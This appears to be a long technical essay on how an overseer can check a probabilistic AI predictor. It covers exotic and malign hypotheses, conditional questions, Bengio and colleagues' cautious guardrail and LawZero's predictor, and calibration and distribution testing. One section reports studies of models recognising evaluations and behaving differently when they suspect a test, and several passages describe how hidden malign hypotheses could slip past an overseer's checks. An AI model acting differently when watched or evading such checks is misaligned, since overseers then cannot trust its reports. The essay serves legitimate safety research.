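The first two answers already reveal a lot. Let p be the plain report, q the answer under ordinary assumptions, and w the weight of everything those assumptions exclude. The excluded hypotheses can give the event a probability of at most 100%, so p ≤ (1 − w)q + w. Rearranging gives

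w ≥ (p − q) / (1 − q)

For the dam, this minimum is 53.9%, not far below the actual 60%. If the plain report is lower than the conditional one, the minimum is (q − p)/q instead. For example, a predictor that answered 0.3% overall but 2% under ordinary assumptions would have at least 85% of its weight on hypotheses outside those assumptions.

If the predictor gave the first two answers in the table but put only a 1% chance on the records being unreal, its answers would be logically inconsistent. The overseer would then know that the report rested on something other than the ordinary account, even though the predictor had not said what it was.

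For rare events, the ratio between the two answers is more informative than the difference. If the exotic hypothesis has a weight of only 2.2%, the answers differ by less than two percentage points, but the answer under ordinary assumptions is half the original.

### What counts as ordinary

The assumptions should concern where the data come from, not whether anything surprising happens. Suppose saboteurs account for half a percentage point of the engineer's 2% estimate. An overseer who asked the predictor to assume that nobody interferes with the dam would get about 1.5%, because that assumption excludes sabotage, a real danger, as well as simulation. A better assumption is that the inspection reports and instrument readings come from a physical dam and that nobody produced them to influence the forecast. This excludes both curious and malign simulators but still allows for saboteurs.

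Adding one assumption at a time can show what the exotic hypothesis is about. If the answer stays at 54.8% when the predictor assumes that the instruments work, but falls to 2% when it assumes that the dam is physical, the high estimate comes from hypotheses in which the dam is not physical, rather than from faulty instruments.

The conditional answer isn't always better. A gambler who assumes a roulette wheel is fair gets the right odds for a fair wheel, but loses money if the wheel is rigged. In the dam example, Matolcsi's argument about stakes gives the overseer a reason to act on the 2%, because the decision matters far more if the dam is real.

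Conditional questions also don't reveal a missing hypothesis. A predictor whose model leaves out the quarry would answer 2% with or without the assumptions.

### Facts and observations

The idea of steering a predictor through assumptions comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), which also describes much of what can go wrong. They wanted language models to produce useful research by predicting what careful human researchers would write. They worried mainly that a model might instead predict the output of a malign AI.

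A language model's training data is like the pictures from a camera, and a user can condition the model's predictions only on what the camera shows. Suppose it shows a diamond in a vault. The user can ask what the model predicts the camera will show next given that picture, but not given that the diamond is really there, because a thief could have produced the same picture by putting a screen in front of the camera.

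Suppose the overseer adds to the prompt the sentence "These records come from a real dam." A predictor that treats the sentence as one more observation will compare how likely the sentence is under each hypothesis. Simulators who copied the real record would copy this sentence too, so the hypotheses' weights wouldn't change and the answer would still be 54.8%. The predictor would answer 2% only if it assumed the sentence was true.

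An overseer might try to make the premise more convincing by adding details, such as signed statements from ten engineers who have inspected the concrete, but this can backfire. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden agent who can stage any evidence, and the detailed premise has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the ordinary account. If the hidden agent would almost certainly stage that evidence, conditioning on the premise raises the agent's probability to about 99%. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a premise becomes dangerous once it is less probable than the hidden agent was initially.

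They suggest lowering that starting probability for hidden AI systems by training only on data from an earlier time, when such systems were less likely to exist. They know of no similar remedy for simulation hypotheses, because anything in a premise could also happen in a simulation. They would prefer a predictor that assumes its data comes from one particular physical process and never considers alternatives. They think confirming that a model works this way would require tools for inspecting its internals.

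A model may also take an unusual premise as a sign that it is reading fiction. Hubinger and colleagues gave an early GPT-3.5 model excerpts from newspaper articles with the dates changed. The model often judged articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. It could reject an article with the date 2050 and accept it again with the date 2100. Developers now train assistants to go along with hypotheticals, so a simple premise probably works better today.

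Conditional questions also depend on a connection between the predictor's words and the hypothesis. A network might represent the simulation story in a form that no English sentence describes, and then asking it to assume that the dam is real might have no effect on that story.

A malign hypothesis is even harder to detect. If the predictor forecasts facts about the world, assuming that the dam is real rules out the hypothesis and its agents. But if it forecasts which answer will appear on the screen, the agents choose that answer too, and they can choose 90% for both questions. If the ordinary hypothesis also gives 2% for both, the predictor will report 54.8% twice. A large gap is therefore good evidence that something unusual is affecting the answer, but finding no gap is only weak evidence against a malign hypothesis.

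### Models that suspect a test

Current language models often consider the unusual hypothesis that somebody is testing them. Like the simulation story, this hypothesis concerns where the data come from and may change the answer, but it is often true, and researchers have measured it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. When one transcript of each kind was picked at random, the models had rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

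The results also depended on the questions. Using the same questions for every model, rather than the best ones for each, understated a model's ability by up to eight points on this scale. Similarly, an overseer who asks about simulations in only one way could miss a hypothesis that another wording would reveal.

Models voice the suspicion that they are being tested less often than they can recognize tests when asked. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) checked the written reasoning of 15 models. For 11 of them, fewer than 5% of the traces showed the suspicion under any of the four conditions. The rate can be much higher in safety tests. Li and colleagues cite 2025 reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced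 the suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during training.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's suspicion that it is being tested without waiting for the model to state it. Aranguri inserts a sentence that states the suspicion and measures the probability the model assigns to its words. This method distinguished tests from real use with a tenth to a hundredth as many samples of the model's output, and the signal was present before the model had written any reasoning. An overseer with access to a predictor's output probabilities could do the same with the sentence "These records may come from a simulation."

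Evidence is mixed on whether the suspicion changes what models do. According to the same review, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that voicing it had little effect on the benchmark behavior of openly available reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that models behaved more safely when they voiced it, and that voicing it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Schoen and colleagues trained models on documents describing how tests are designed, and the models then scored as safer without voicing any suspicion.

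*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites further work in which whether a model recognized a test and whether it acted on that recognition varied independently. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated.

These experiments mostly measured refusals and safety scores, so they don't show how much such a suspicion would change a probability estimate. But a hypothesis about the source of a question can apparently affect a model's behavior without appearing in its reasoning, so an overseer can't count on learning of it without asking.

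### Using the most cautious plausible hypothesis

An overseer who can see the hypotheses separately doesn't have to average them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety decisions on the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows who. Averaging their estimates could hide that member's warning. If the committee instead adopts any member's highest estimate of harm, its estimate can't be too low.

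Hypotheses are not all equally plausible, so the proposed rule considers only those with enough posterior weight:

1. Rank the hypotheses from the highest weight to the lowest.
2. Keep a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining hypotheses gives.
4. Block the action if this probability exceeds a chosen limit.

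The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the true hypothesis's prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from step 3 is then never below the true probability of harm for any action.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, which also limits false alarms in the betting test. If the true hypothesis generates the data, the inverse of its posterior weight does not grow on average, so the chance that the weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. While the weight stays above that level, it is also above α, so step 2 keeps the true hypothesis.

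This rule can use hypotheses that fit past data equally well. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when instruments record harm. Their predictions agree until somebody tampers with the instruments. If α is small enough, the rule very probably keeps both hypotheses, so it can block the first attempt at tampering.

They tested the rule in a game with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of those features that were also in a hidden pattern. There were 1,024 possible patterns. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so the guardrail had to block levers whose rewards were likely to exceed the threshold.

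Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to zero blocked almost every lever, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to one, it blocked few levers, and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the ordinary averaged probability. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule in practice, although the averaged probability lacks the guarantee.

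The true pattern had a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 1 in 20,000. With larger values of α, the estimates were high enough more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly because of the safer levers. When a lever had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

### How an exotic hypothesis can block harmless actions

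Because α has to be small, exotic hypotheses can strongly affect the cautious rule's estimate. Suppose α is 1 in 20,000 and the simulation story has a weight of 1 in 10,000. The story adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to the engineer's 2% in the average, but it still counts as plausible under the cautious rule. The rule therefore puts the chance of failure at 90% and forbids keeping the reservoir full.

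Another exotic hypothesis, in which draining the reservoir causes a disaster downstream, could block that action too. Simulators who wanted to paralyze the overseer would need only a tiny share of the weight.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for independent observations. It uses the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and probability of harm. For the dam, the rule switches to the simulation story once that story's weight exceeds about 2.2%, and the estimate jumps from 2% to 90%. The rule's proof assumes that no two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the data, but the dam's two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the past record.

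They list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior might help. Michael Cohen, one of the paper's lead authors, had already designed, with Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, a system that imitates a human mentor and asks for help when its hypotheses about what the mentor would do disagree. It selects the leading hypotheses by a similar rule. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest that any of these hypotheses assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor to choose.

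Suppose the demonstrator is a dam engineer, and the two hypotheses disagree about what the engineer would do:

| | Ordinary | Exotic | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reservoir full | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| Drain it | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| Ask the engineer | | | 88% |

The exotic hypothesis can make the imitator ask for help but can't make it drain the reservoir. If the ordinary hypothesis is true and remains among the leaders, the imitator has at most a 2% chance of draining the reservoir on its own, whatever the weights are.

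The engineer's choice is also evidence. If the engineer keeps the reservoir full, the exotic hypothesis's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.13, and then to 0.015 after a second such choice. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.4, a 95% guarantee requires α to be just under 0.02, so the imitator would drop the exotic hypothesis after the second choice. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, under their assumptions, requests for help become rare over time.

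The overseer gets this evidence without waiting to see whether the dam fails, though it takes some of the engineer's time. But the imitator can only do what the demonstrator would have done, so it can't help with questions that no available expert can answer. Those questions are often the reason for consulting a highly capable predictor.

### LawZero's proposed predictor

Conditional questions and the cautious rule would both be easier to use with a predictor whose hypotheses were explicit. LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed such a predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety.

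The design separates facts from claims in the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Most other text becomes a record that somebody said something, for example that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward. The claim itself becomes a separate statement, whose truth the predictor can't observe and has to infer. If this works, an overseer can ask about the diamond itself instead of the camera's picture.

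A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might help answer a question. The predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, averages over them to get its answer, and can show them to the overseer. For the dam, the list might include "These records come from a simulation", with a probability of 60%. An engineer reading the list might notice that the quarry is missing, even if blasting hasn't started and so past data couldn't reveal the omission.

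The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and training doesn't reward or select it for what happens after people act on its forecasts. Later events can enter the data only for a future training run. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid a system that learns to choose answers for their effects, such as getting someone to drain a reservoir.

A guardrail then uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

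The paper sets requirements for this system but does not present a working version. For example, it gives no complete algorithm for separating facts from claims, and it reports no experiments.

### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

The safety theorem considers all the predictors that training could produce. It groups them by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the intended posterior. A predictor is dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The theorem then states:

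P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's parameters are still random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether C and R are really small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. Their example is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. The predictor might have to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If one predictor in 100 made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000).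 They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

They apply the same reasoning to a predictor that gives the hypothesis of a hidden malicious agent more weight than the intended posterior does. Such a predictor would be dangerous only if it underestimated harm in many related cases while staying accurate enough elsewhere to keep its training loss low. Training doesn't directly reward this combination, so it could become common only if it happened to accompany something that training does reward.

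However, one wrong weight can cause many errors. If the predictor's answers come from a mixture, raising the simulation story's weight from near zero to 0.6 changes thousands of answers, all in ways that fit that story. If one predictor in 100 had this wrong weight and was dangerous because of it, the share of dangerous predictors would be at least one in 100, not 10^(−20,000).

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a general version of this problem. Their estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors vary widely with little effect on the training loss. They also require a minimum share of the training questions to be about safety, so a wrong weight that affected many of those questions would be penalized more heavily in training. They say C and R can't be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one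 group could refute a proposed value of R, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

The argument also does not cover harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause. It may therefore not cover the dam, since one wrong forecast could empty the reservoir or leave people in the valley.

### When the intended posterior favors the exotic hypothesis

The theorem limits departures from the intended posterior. If that posterior gives the simulation story a weight of 0.6, a perfect predictor reports 54.8% and makes no error by this standard. Bengio and colleagues state that the safety of the posterior itself is a separate assumption.

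Whether the assumption holds depends partly on the prior. They call for a broad, neutral prior and suggest one that favors short descriptions. They expect the mechanisms behind a complicated harm to receive only a small share of the prior probability. Christiano's argument about the Solomonoff prior, which also favors short descriptions, is a reason to doubt this, because a short program could run a universe in which malicious agents evolve.

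LawZero's design differs from Solomonoff induction in two ways that might help. It represents the predictor's released answers as events in the world, which may address part of Wyeth's complaint about predictors that leave themselves out of their model of the world. It also requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This requirement seems to exclude a bare hypothesis that the record is faithful until this year and false afterwards, but it might not exclude a universe of simulators whose motives never change and who always planned to intervene this year.

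In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues argue that if a malicious-agent explanation did dominate the posterior, overseers could discover it by asking for the predictor's explanations. They add that the guardrail would become more cautious, because such a posterior would predict that the agent will cause harm.

The point about caution doesn't cover simulators who stage a reassuring future. Suppose a dam has serious cracks and a 30% chance of failing under the ordinary hypothesis. The predictor gives a weight of 0.6 to the hypothesis that simulators plan to show the dam standing, under which the chance of failure is only 0.1%. It therefore reports 12.1%, which doesn't trigger a guardrail set to act at 20%.

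Asking for explanations is more promising, because the simulation story could appear among the statements behind the answer, and a conditional question could then reveal the 30%. This works only if the Explainer proposes the story. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs it never expresses in statements, but they reply that such beliefs would be dangerous only if they caused coordinated departures from the posterior, which their theorem is supposed to make unlikely. That reply does not help if the posterior itself is the problem.

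### Whether the truth is on the list

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on both of Bengio's proposals, objects that the harm bound holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list and has a positive prior. To confirm this for a system used in many areas, an overseer would have to show that the system's model of the world is adequate. The note argues that this is much of what the guarantee was supposed to establish, so the reasoning is circular. It still accepts the bound as a real theorem and credits the researchers with stating the condition openly.

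The note also objects that LawZero's predictor lacks goals only until somebody builds it into a system that acts, and that no theorem about training can stop somebody from doing so. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a system could be an agent. They propose that the surrounding code follow explicit, audited rules, which its developers would have to commit to keeping.

The first objection has partial answers. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, belief still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth when the truth is not among those considered. But the closest hypothesis can understate the danger, as Model A did with extreme floods. LawZero's 2026 design instead allows hypotheses in any combination of ordinary language, mathematics and code, so that they can express every known scientific theory.

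A list that broad is more likely to include the truth, but it makes the cautious rule harder to use. Suppose the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a prior of 2^(−1,000). A 95% guarantee would then require α below about 2^(−1,004). With such a small α, the rule would keep an enormous number of exotic hypotheses, and any one of them could block a harmless action.

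## What happens as the number of possible answers grows

A longer list of hypotheses makes the cautious rule harder to use, and a longer list of possible answers makes most of the other checks harder. "Will the dam fail?" has two possible answers, "Which of its 100 sections will leak first?" has 100, and a request for a repair plan has more than anyone could list. Below, k is the number of possible answers, and a forecast gives a probability to each.

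### Too many forecasts to check

With two possible answers, an overseer can check calibration by sorting forecasts into ten or twenty bins. With k answers, full calibration requires that whenever the predictor gives a particular list of k probabilities, the answers occur with those frequencies, so the overseer needs a bin for every such list.

The number of lists grows exponentially with k. Suppose a forecast gives 2% to each of 50 dam sections and nothing to the other 50. There are about 10^29 ways to choose the 50 sections. Coarser bins don't help, because rounding each probability to the nearest 10% would turn all of these forecasts into the same list of zeros.

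Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, prove that any test needs a number of observed outcomes exponential in k, the number of possible answers, to tell a perfectly calibrated predictor from one that is far from calibrated. Their proof compares two worlds in which a predictor picks its forecasts at random from a huge set of very different ones. In the first world, every outcome is a fresh draw from the stated probabilities. In the second, the outcome is drawn only the first time a forecast appears, and the same outcome follows every time that forecast returns. The second predictor is badly miscalibrated because it spreads its probability over many answers when only one ever follows a given forecast.

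The two worlds produce identical data until some forecast appears twice. As in the birthday problem, if N forecasts are equally likely, the first repeat comes after about 1.25√N questions on average, or 1.25 million questions for a trillion possible forecasts. N grows exponentially with k, so the number of questions needed to see a repeat does too.

### Testing sets of answers instead

Gopalan and colleagues describe weaker kinds of calibration with a formula that works like a betting test:

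error = max over w in W of | average of Σᵢ wᵢ(v) (yᵢ − vᵢ) |

Here vᵢ is the forecast probability of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if not. The rule w maps the forecast to a stake between −1 and 1 on each answer, so the sum is the profit from betting at the predictor's prices. Full calibration allows every possible rule. A smaller set of rules W gives a weaker test that may need less data.

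One weak version, class-wise calibration, checks each answer separately. Gopalan and colleagues point out that a predictor could pass for "cat" and for "dog" but be wrong about "cat or dog". The same can happen with the causes of dam failures. In this example, each row describes a quarter of the cases:

| Forecast: overtopping | Forecast: erosion | Forecast: either | Actual: overtopping | Actual: erosion | Actual: either |
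|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Overtopping happens 10% of the time when the predictor gives it a 10% chance, and 30% of the time when the predictor gives it a 30% chance. The same is true of erosion. But one or the other happens 40% of the time, whether the predictor puts the combined chance at 20%, 40% or 60%.

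Gopalan and colleagues propose projected smooth calibration, which covers questions of the form "Is the answer in this set?" For every set of answers, the predictor's total probability for the set must be close to the forecasts of some perfectly calibrated yes-or-no forecaster. With k possible answers, testing this to within an error α takes k^O(1/α) outcomes and a similar amount of computation. Both are polynomial in k for any fixed α, but they can still be enormous. If the constant in the exponent were 1, testing 100 answers to within 0.1 would take 100^10, or 10^20, outcomes. An overseer who cares only about sets of at most m answers needs only m^O(1/α) outcomes.

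The guarantee covers each set separately. The calibrated forecasters that match different sets may be inconsistent with one another, so there may be no single calibrated forecast over all k answers that is close to the predictor's.

The smoothness matters too. An overseer who evacuates whenever the probability of a dangerous set exceeds 10% might want a guarantee for exactly the cases above that threshold. An earlier notion, decision calibration, provides this and needs only a polynomial number of outcomes. But Gopalan and colleagues show that finding the violations probably takes more than polynomial computing time, so enough data alone would not suffice.

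### Errors spread thinly over many bins

Another way to weaken full calibration is to change how the errors add up. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓ_p Error*, define

error = ( Σ_b Σᵢ e_bi^p )^(1/p)

where e_bi is the gap between forecast and frequency for answer i in bin b, multiplied by the share of forecasts in that bin. With p = 1, this is the expected calibration error for k answers. As p grows, the largest gaps count for more, and in the limit only the largest one counts.

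For every p above 1, there is a method that repairs an existing predictor with almost no loss of accuracy. It needs a manageable number of outcomes, which grows only with the logarithm of k. It works because rare bins hardly matter when p exceeds 1. In the limit of large p, a bin with less than 1% of the forecasts can't contribute an error above 0.01, so the overseer can ignore all but about 100 bins.

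The exponent makes a large difference. For an error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 40,000 outcomes at p = 2 and about 10^28 at p = 1.1. But much worse predictors can pass the test at p = 2. Suppose a predictor uses 10,000 bins equally often, and in each bin it overstates one answer's probability by 50 percentage points and understates another's by the same amount. Its error is 1.0 at p = 1 but 0.007 at p = 2. An exotic hypothesis that affects many rare forecasts would produce errors of this kind.

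### Producing calibrated forecasts

Producing calibrated forecasts is easier than testing somebody else's, because the producer can stick to a few different forecasts. If the outcomes all come from one fixed source, the producer can state their overall frequencies every time.

Calibration is harder when an opponent may choose the sequence of outcomes. Foster and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can still become calibrated on yes-or-no questions in this case. Extended to k answers, their method needs about (1/ε)^k rounds to reach an average error of ε. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, found the first method for which the number of rounds is polynomial in k for a fixed ε, roughly k^(1/ε²).

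Peng's forecaster picks at random among about ln(k)/ε² simple sub-forecasters. Each uses the answers' frequencies over a recent period as its forecast, and the periods range from very long to very short. If frequencies over a long period predict the next outcomes poorly, outcomes within shorter periods must be more concentrated on a few answers than outcomes overall. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, then falls from the longer periods to the shorter ones. It starts at no more than ln k and can't go below zero, so only a limited number of sub-forecasters can do badly.

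*High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (Fishelson, Golowich et al., 2025) derives the same bound more simply. Swap regret is the loss a forecaster could have avoided by consistently replacing one forecast with another, such as giving 40% every time it gave 30%. Under a proper scoring rule, the best replacement for a forecast is the frequency with which the event happened when that forecast was given. A forecaster with little swap regret is therefore well calibrated, and existing methods for reducing swap regret can produce well-calibrated forecasts.

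*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, October 2026) reduced the number of rounds to k^O(1/ε). Its forecaster averages past outcomes with weights of 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, from newest to oldest, then chooses among its stored averages with the same weights. The same bound holds for forecasting k yes-or-no events at once, such as whether each of 100 dams will fail, when each forecast's error is that of the worst-predicted dam. All earlier methods for that problem needed a number of rounds exponential in k.

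The figures below use ε = 0.1 and set the unknown constants in the exponents to 1. They show how the bounds grow, but they are not estimates of the number of rounds needed.

| Possible answers | Older methods, (1/ε)^k | Peng, k^(1/ε²) | Fishelson and Mohri, k^(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^200 | 10^20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^1,000,000 | 10^600 | 10^60 |

Peng proves that any method needs at least k^Ω(log(1/ε)) rounds, so no method can be fast in both k and ε. Fishelson and colleagues strengthen this by showing that, when k is large enough, the number of rounds must grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

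Peng's lower bound holds even for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities every day. An honest expert may give a slightly different list of probabilities each time, so the overseer has only one outcome to compare with each list. A correct forecast of 1% for each of 100 sections differs from any single outcome by a total of 1.98, out of a possible 2. A large measured calibration error is therefore no evidence against the predictor when there are many answers and few rounds.

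### Repeated draws from one distribution

Testing takes far less data if the predictor gives a single forecast and the overseer can observe many outcomes from the same source. Suppose the predictor states how often each of k kinds of fault occurs in one type of dam gate, and thousands of these gates are in use. The overseer wants to know whether the stated distribution is right or is off by at least ε, meaning that for some set of faults the stated and true probabilities differ by ε or more.

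*Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) cites the established result that this takes on the order of √k/ε² observations. Estimating the whole distribution from scratch takes on the order of k/ε². For ε = 0.1, with constants omitted:

| Possible answers | Testing a stated distribution | Estimating the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

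With a million answers and 100,000 observations, most answers never occur. The test counts pairs of observations that match. 100,000 observations form about 5 billion pairs, and about 5,000 of them match if all the answers are equally likely. Suppose half of the answers are really 20% more likely than stated and the other half 20% less likely, so the stated distribution is off by 0.1. The expected number of matches rises to 5,200. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 70, so the overseer would probably notice.

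Making a wrong verdict much less likely takes only moderately more observations. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) shows that when there are many possible answers, the number of observations needed grows with the square root of log(1/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict. Reducing δ from 1% to one in a million takes about 1.7 times as many observations.

The test needs more data if the predictor can't list its probabilities and can only generate answers, as when a language model writes free text. The overseer then has to compare two samples. According to *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016), this takes on the order of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √k/ε² draws from each source, whichever is larger. For a million possible answers and ε = 0.1, that is about 215,000 draws from each.

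The weight of an exotic hypothesis limits how far it can move the forecast. If the hypothesis has a weight of 1%, mixing it into the ordinary forecast changes the probability of any set of answers by at most 0.01. Even if the ordinary forecast is exactly right, detecting a difference that small among a million answers would take on the order of 10 million observations.

### Questions with only one outcome

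Most questions an overseer cares about have a single outcome. For example, a given dam either fails this year or doesn't, and next year's question is a different one. The overseer can pool many questions and check whether the predictor's average forecast matches the average of the true distributions, but this takes much more data.

*Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example. Suppose 50 questions draw on a common list of 100 answers. In one case, each question has a single certain answer that no other question shares. In the other, each question has two equally likely answers that no other question shares. Either way, the overseer sees 50 different answers once each, but the average distribution covers only 50 answers in the first case and all 100 in the second. With one outcome per question, no test can reliably distinguish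 such cases until the number of questions is proportional to the number of possible answers. For a million answers, that means on the order of a million questions instead of 100,000.

*Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples* (2019) does reach the √k/ε² rate with one outcome per source, but for a narrower problem that excludes examples like this one.

Seeing a second outcome for each question would restore most of the efficiency. Garg and colleagues prove that √k/ε² + 1/ε⁴ questions are then enough, up to a constant, provided the overseer keeps track of which outcomes came from the same question. In the example, the two outcomes would always match in the first case and differ half the time in the second. An overseer can run a language model again to get a second output, but can't repeat the year to get a second outcome for a dam. The nearest substitute is to treat two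 similar dams as repeats of one question, which assumes that their true probabilities are the same.

### Coherence among many events

If a predictor lists a probability for each of k answers, the list is easy to check. The numbers must not be negative and must add up to one, and the probability of any set of answers is then the sum of its members' probabilities. Checking is harder when the overseer asks about the sets in separate sessions, as a consistency check requires. There are 2^k sets, which is 1,024 for ten answers and about 10^30 for 100, so as k grows the overseer can test only a tiny fraction of them.

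Questions about combinations of facts also make coherence hard to check. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2^n possible states of the world, and a set of stated probabilities is coherent if some distribution over those states agrees with all of them. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, prove that deciding whether a set is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem remains NP-complete even if each statement involves at most two facts.

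The proof turns a coloring puzzle into a set of probabilities, and the same method works for a schedule of dam inspections. Suppose the predictor gives every dam a one in three chance of being inspected in each of weeks 1, 2 and 3. The predictor is also certain that no dam is inspected twice and that particular pairs of dams are never inspected in the same week. These probabilities are coherent exactly when a valid schedule exists, and finding one can be very hard when there are many dams.

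Conditional probabilities can make the problem even harder. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if a single constraint may combine different conditional events. Researchers believe this class is harder than NP.

Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast method for an easier case, in which each statement links at most two facts and the links form no loops. They also show that if m stated probabilities are coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 states of the world produces them all. A predictor could therefore prove that 1,000 answers are coherent by listing at most 1,001 scenarios with their probabilities, which an overseer could check quickly. To prove incoherence, someone can name a set of bets against the predictor, but checking that the bets win in every possible state may be very hard.

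The list of scenarios might also help because one of them could describe a simulation. But the predictor could choose any list that gives the right probabilities, including one that never mentions a simulation.

### A shift that one statistic misses

With many possible answers, a model can be wrong in ways that have little or no effect on the statistic chosen for a predictive check. In the earlier example, of the million possible answers, half were 20% more likely than under the model and half were 20% less likely. The expected count of any one answer in 100,000 observations is 0.10 under the model and 0.12 or 0.08 in reality, a difference too small to detect. If the statistic is instead the share of observations that fall in a large category with equal numbers of both kinds of answer, its expected value is the same under the model as in reality.

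Checking every answer separately doesn't solve this. A million checks at the usual 5% threshold would raise about 50,000 false alarms, and a threshold strict enough to prevent them would miss small shifts.

Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017) warn in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* that the standard chi-squared and likelihood-ratio tests, which combine all the answers, can perform poorly when there are many categories. The chi-squared test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the answers. If an answer has an expected count of 0.0001 and occurs once, it adds about 10,000 to the total. An answer expected 100 times that occurs 130 times adds only 9, although it is much better evidence of a recurring error. They argue that carefully designed tests can still work well with many categories.

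### Checks that hold up better

The averaging test for updates does not depend much on k, because the overseer can average over a random sample of the possible results. With 100 sampled results, the sample average is typically within five percentage points of the true average, however many results are possible.

Questions about the hypotheses can even become more informative. Let pᵢ be the predictor's plain probability for answer i, and qᵢ its probability under ordinary assumptions. The ordinary hypotheses alone contribute (1 − w)qᵢ to pᵢ, where w is the weight of everything the assumptions exclude. Therefore

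w ≥ 1 − minᵢ (pᵢ / qᵢ)

With two answers, this is the same minimum as before, 53.9% for the dam. Suppose the overseer also asks how the dam will fail, and that in the simulation story it can fail only by overtopping:

| Outcome | Ordinary | Exotic | Plain answer | Plain ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands | 98% | 10% | 45.2% | 0.46 |
| Fails by overtopping | 1% | 90% | 54.4% | 54.4 |
| Fails by erosion | 1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.40 |

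The last row raises the minimum to 60%, which is the actual weight. In general, any answer that the exotic hypothesis rules out but the ordinary one allows reveals the full weight, and a longer list of answers is more likely to include one. This still requires the predictor to interpret the assumptions as intended and report both sets of probabilities honestly.

### How much an answer can convey

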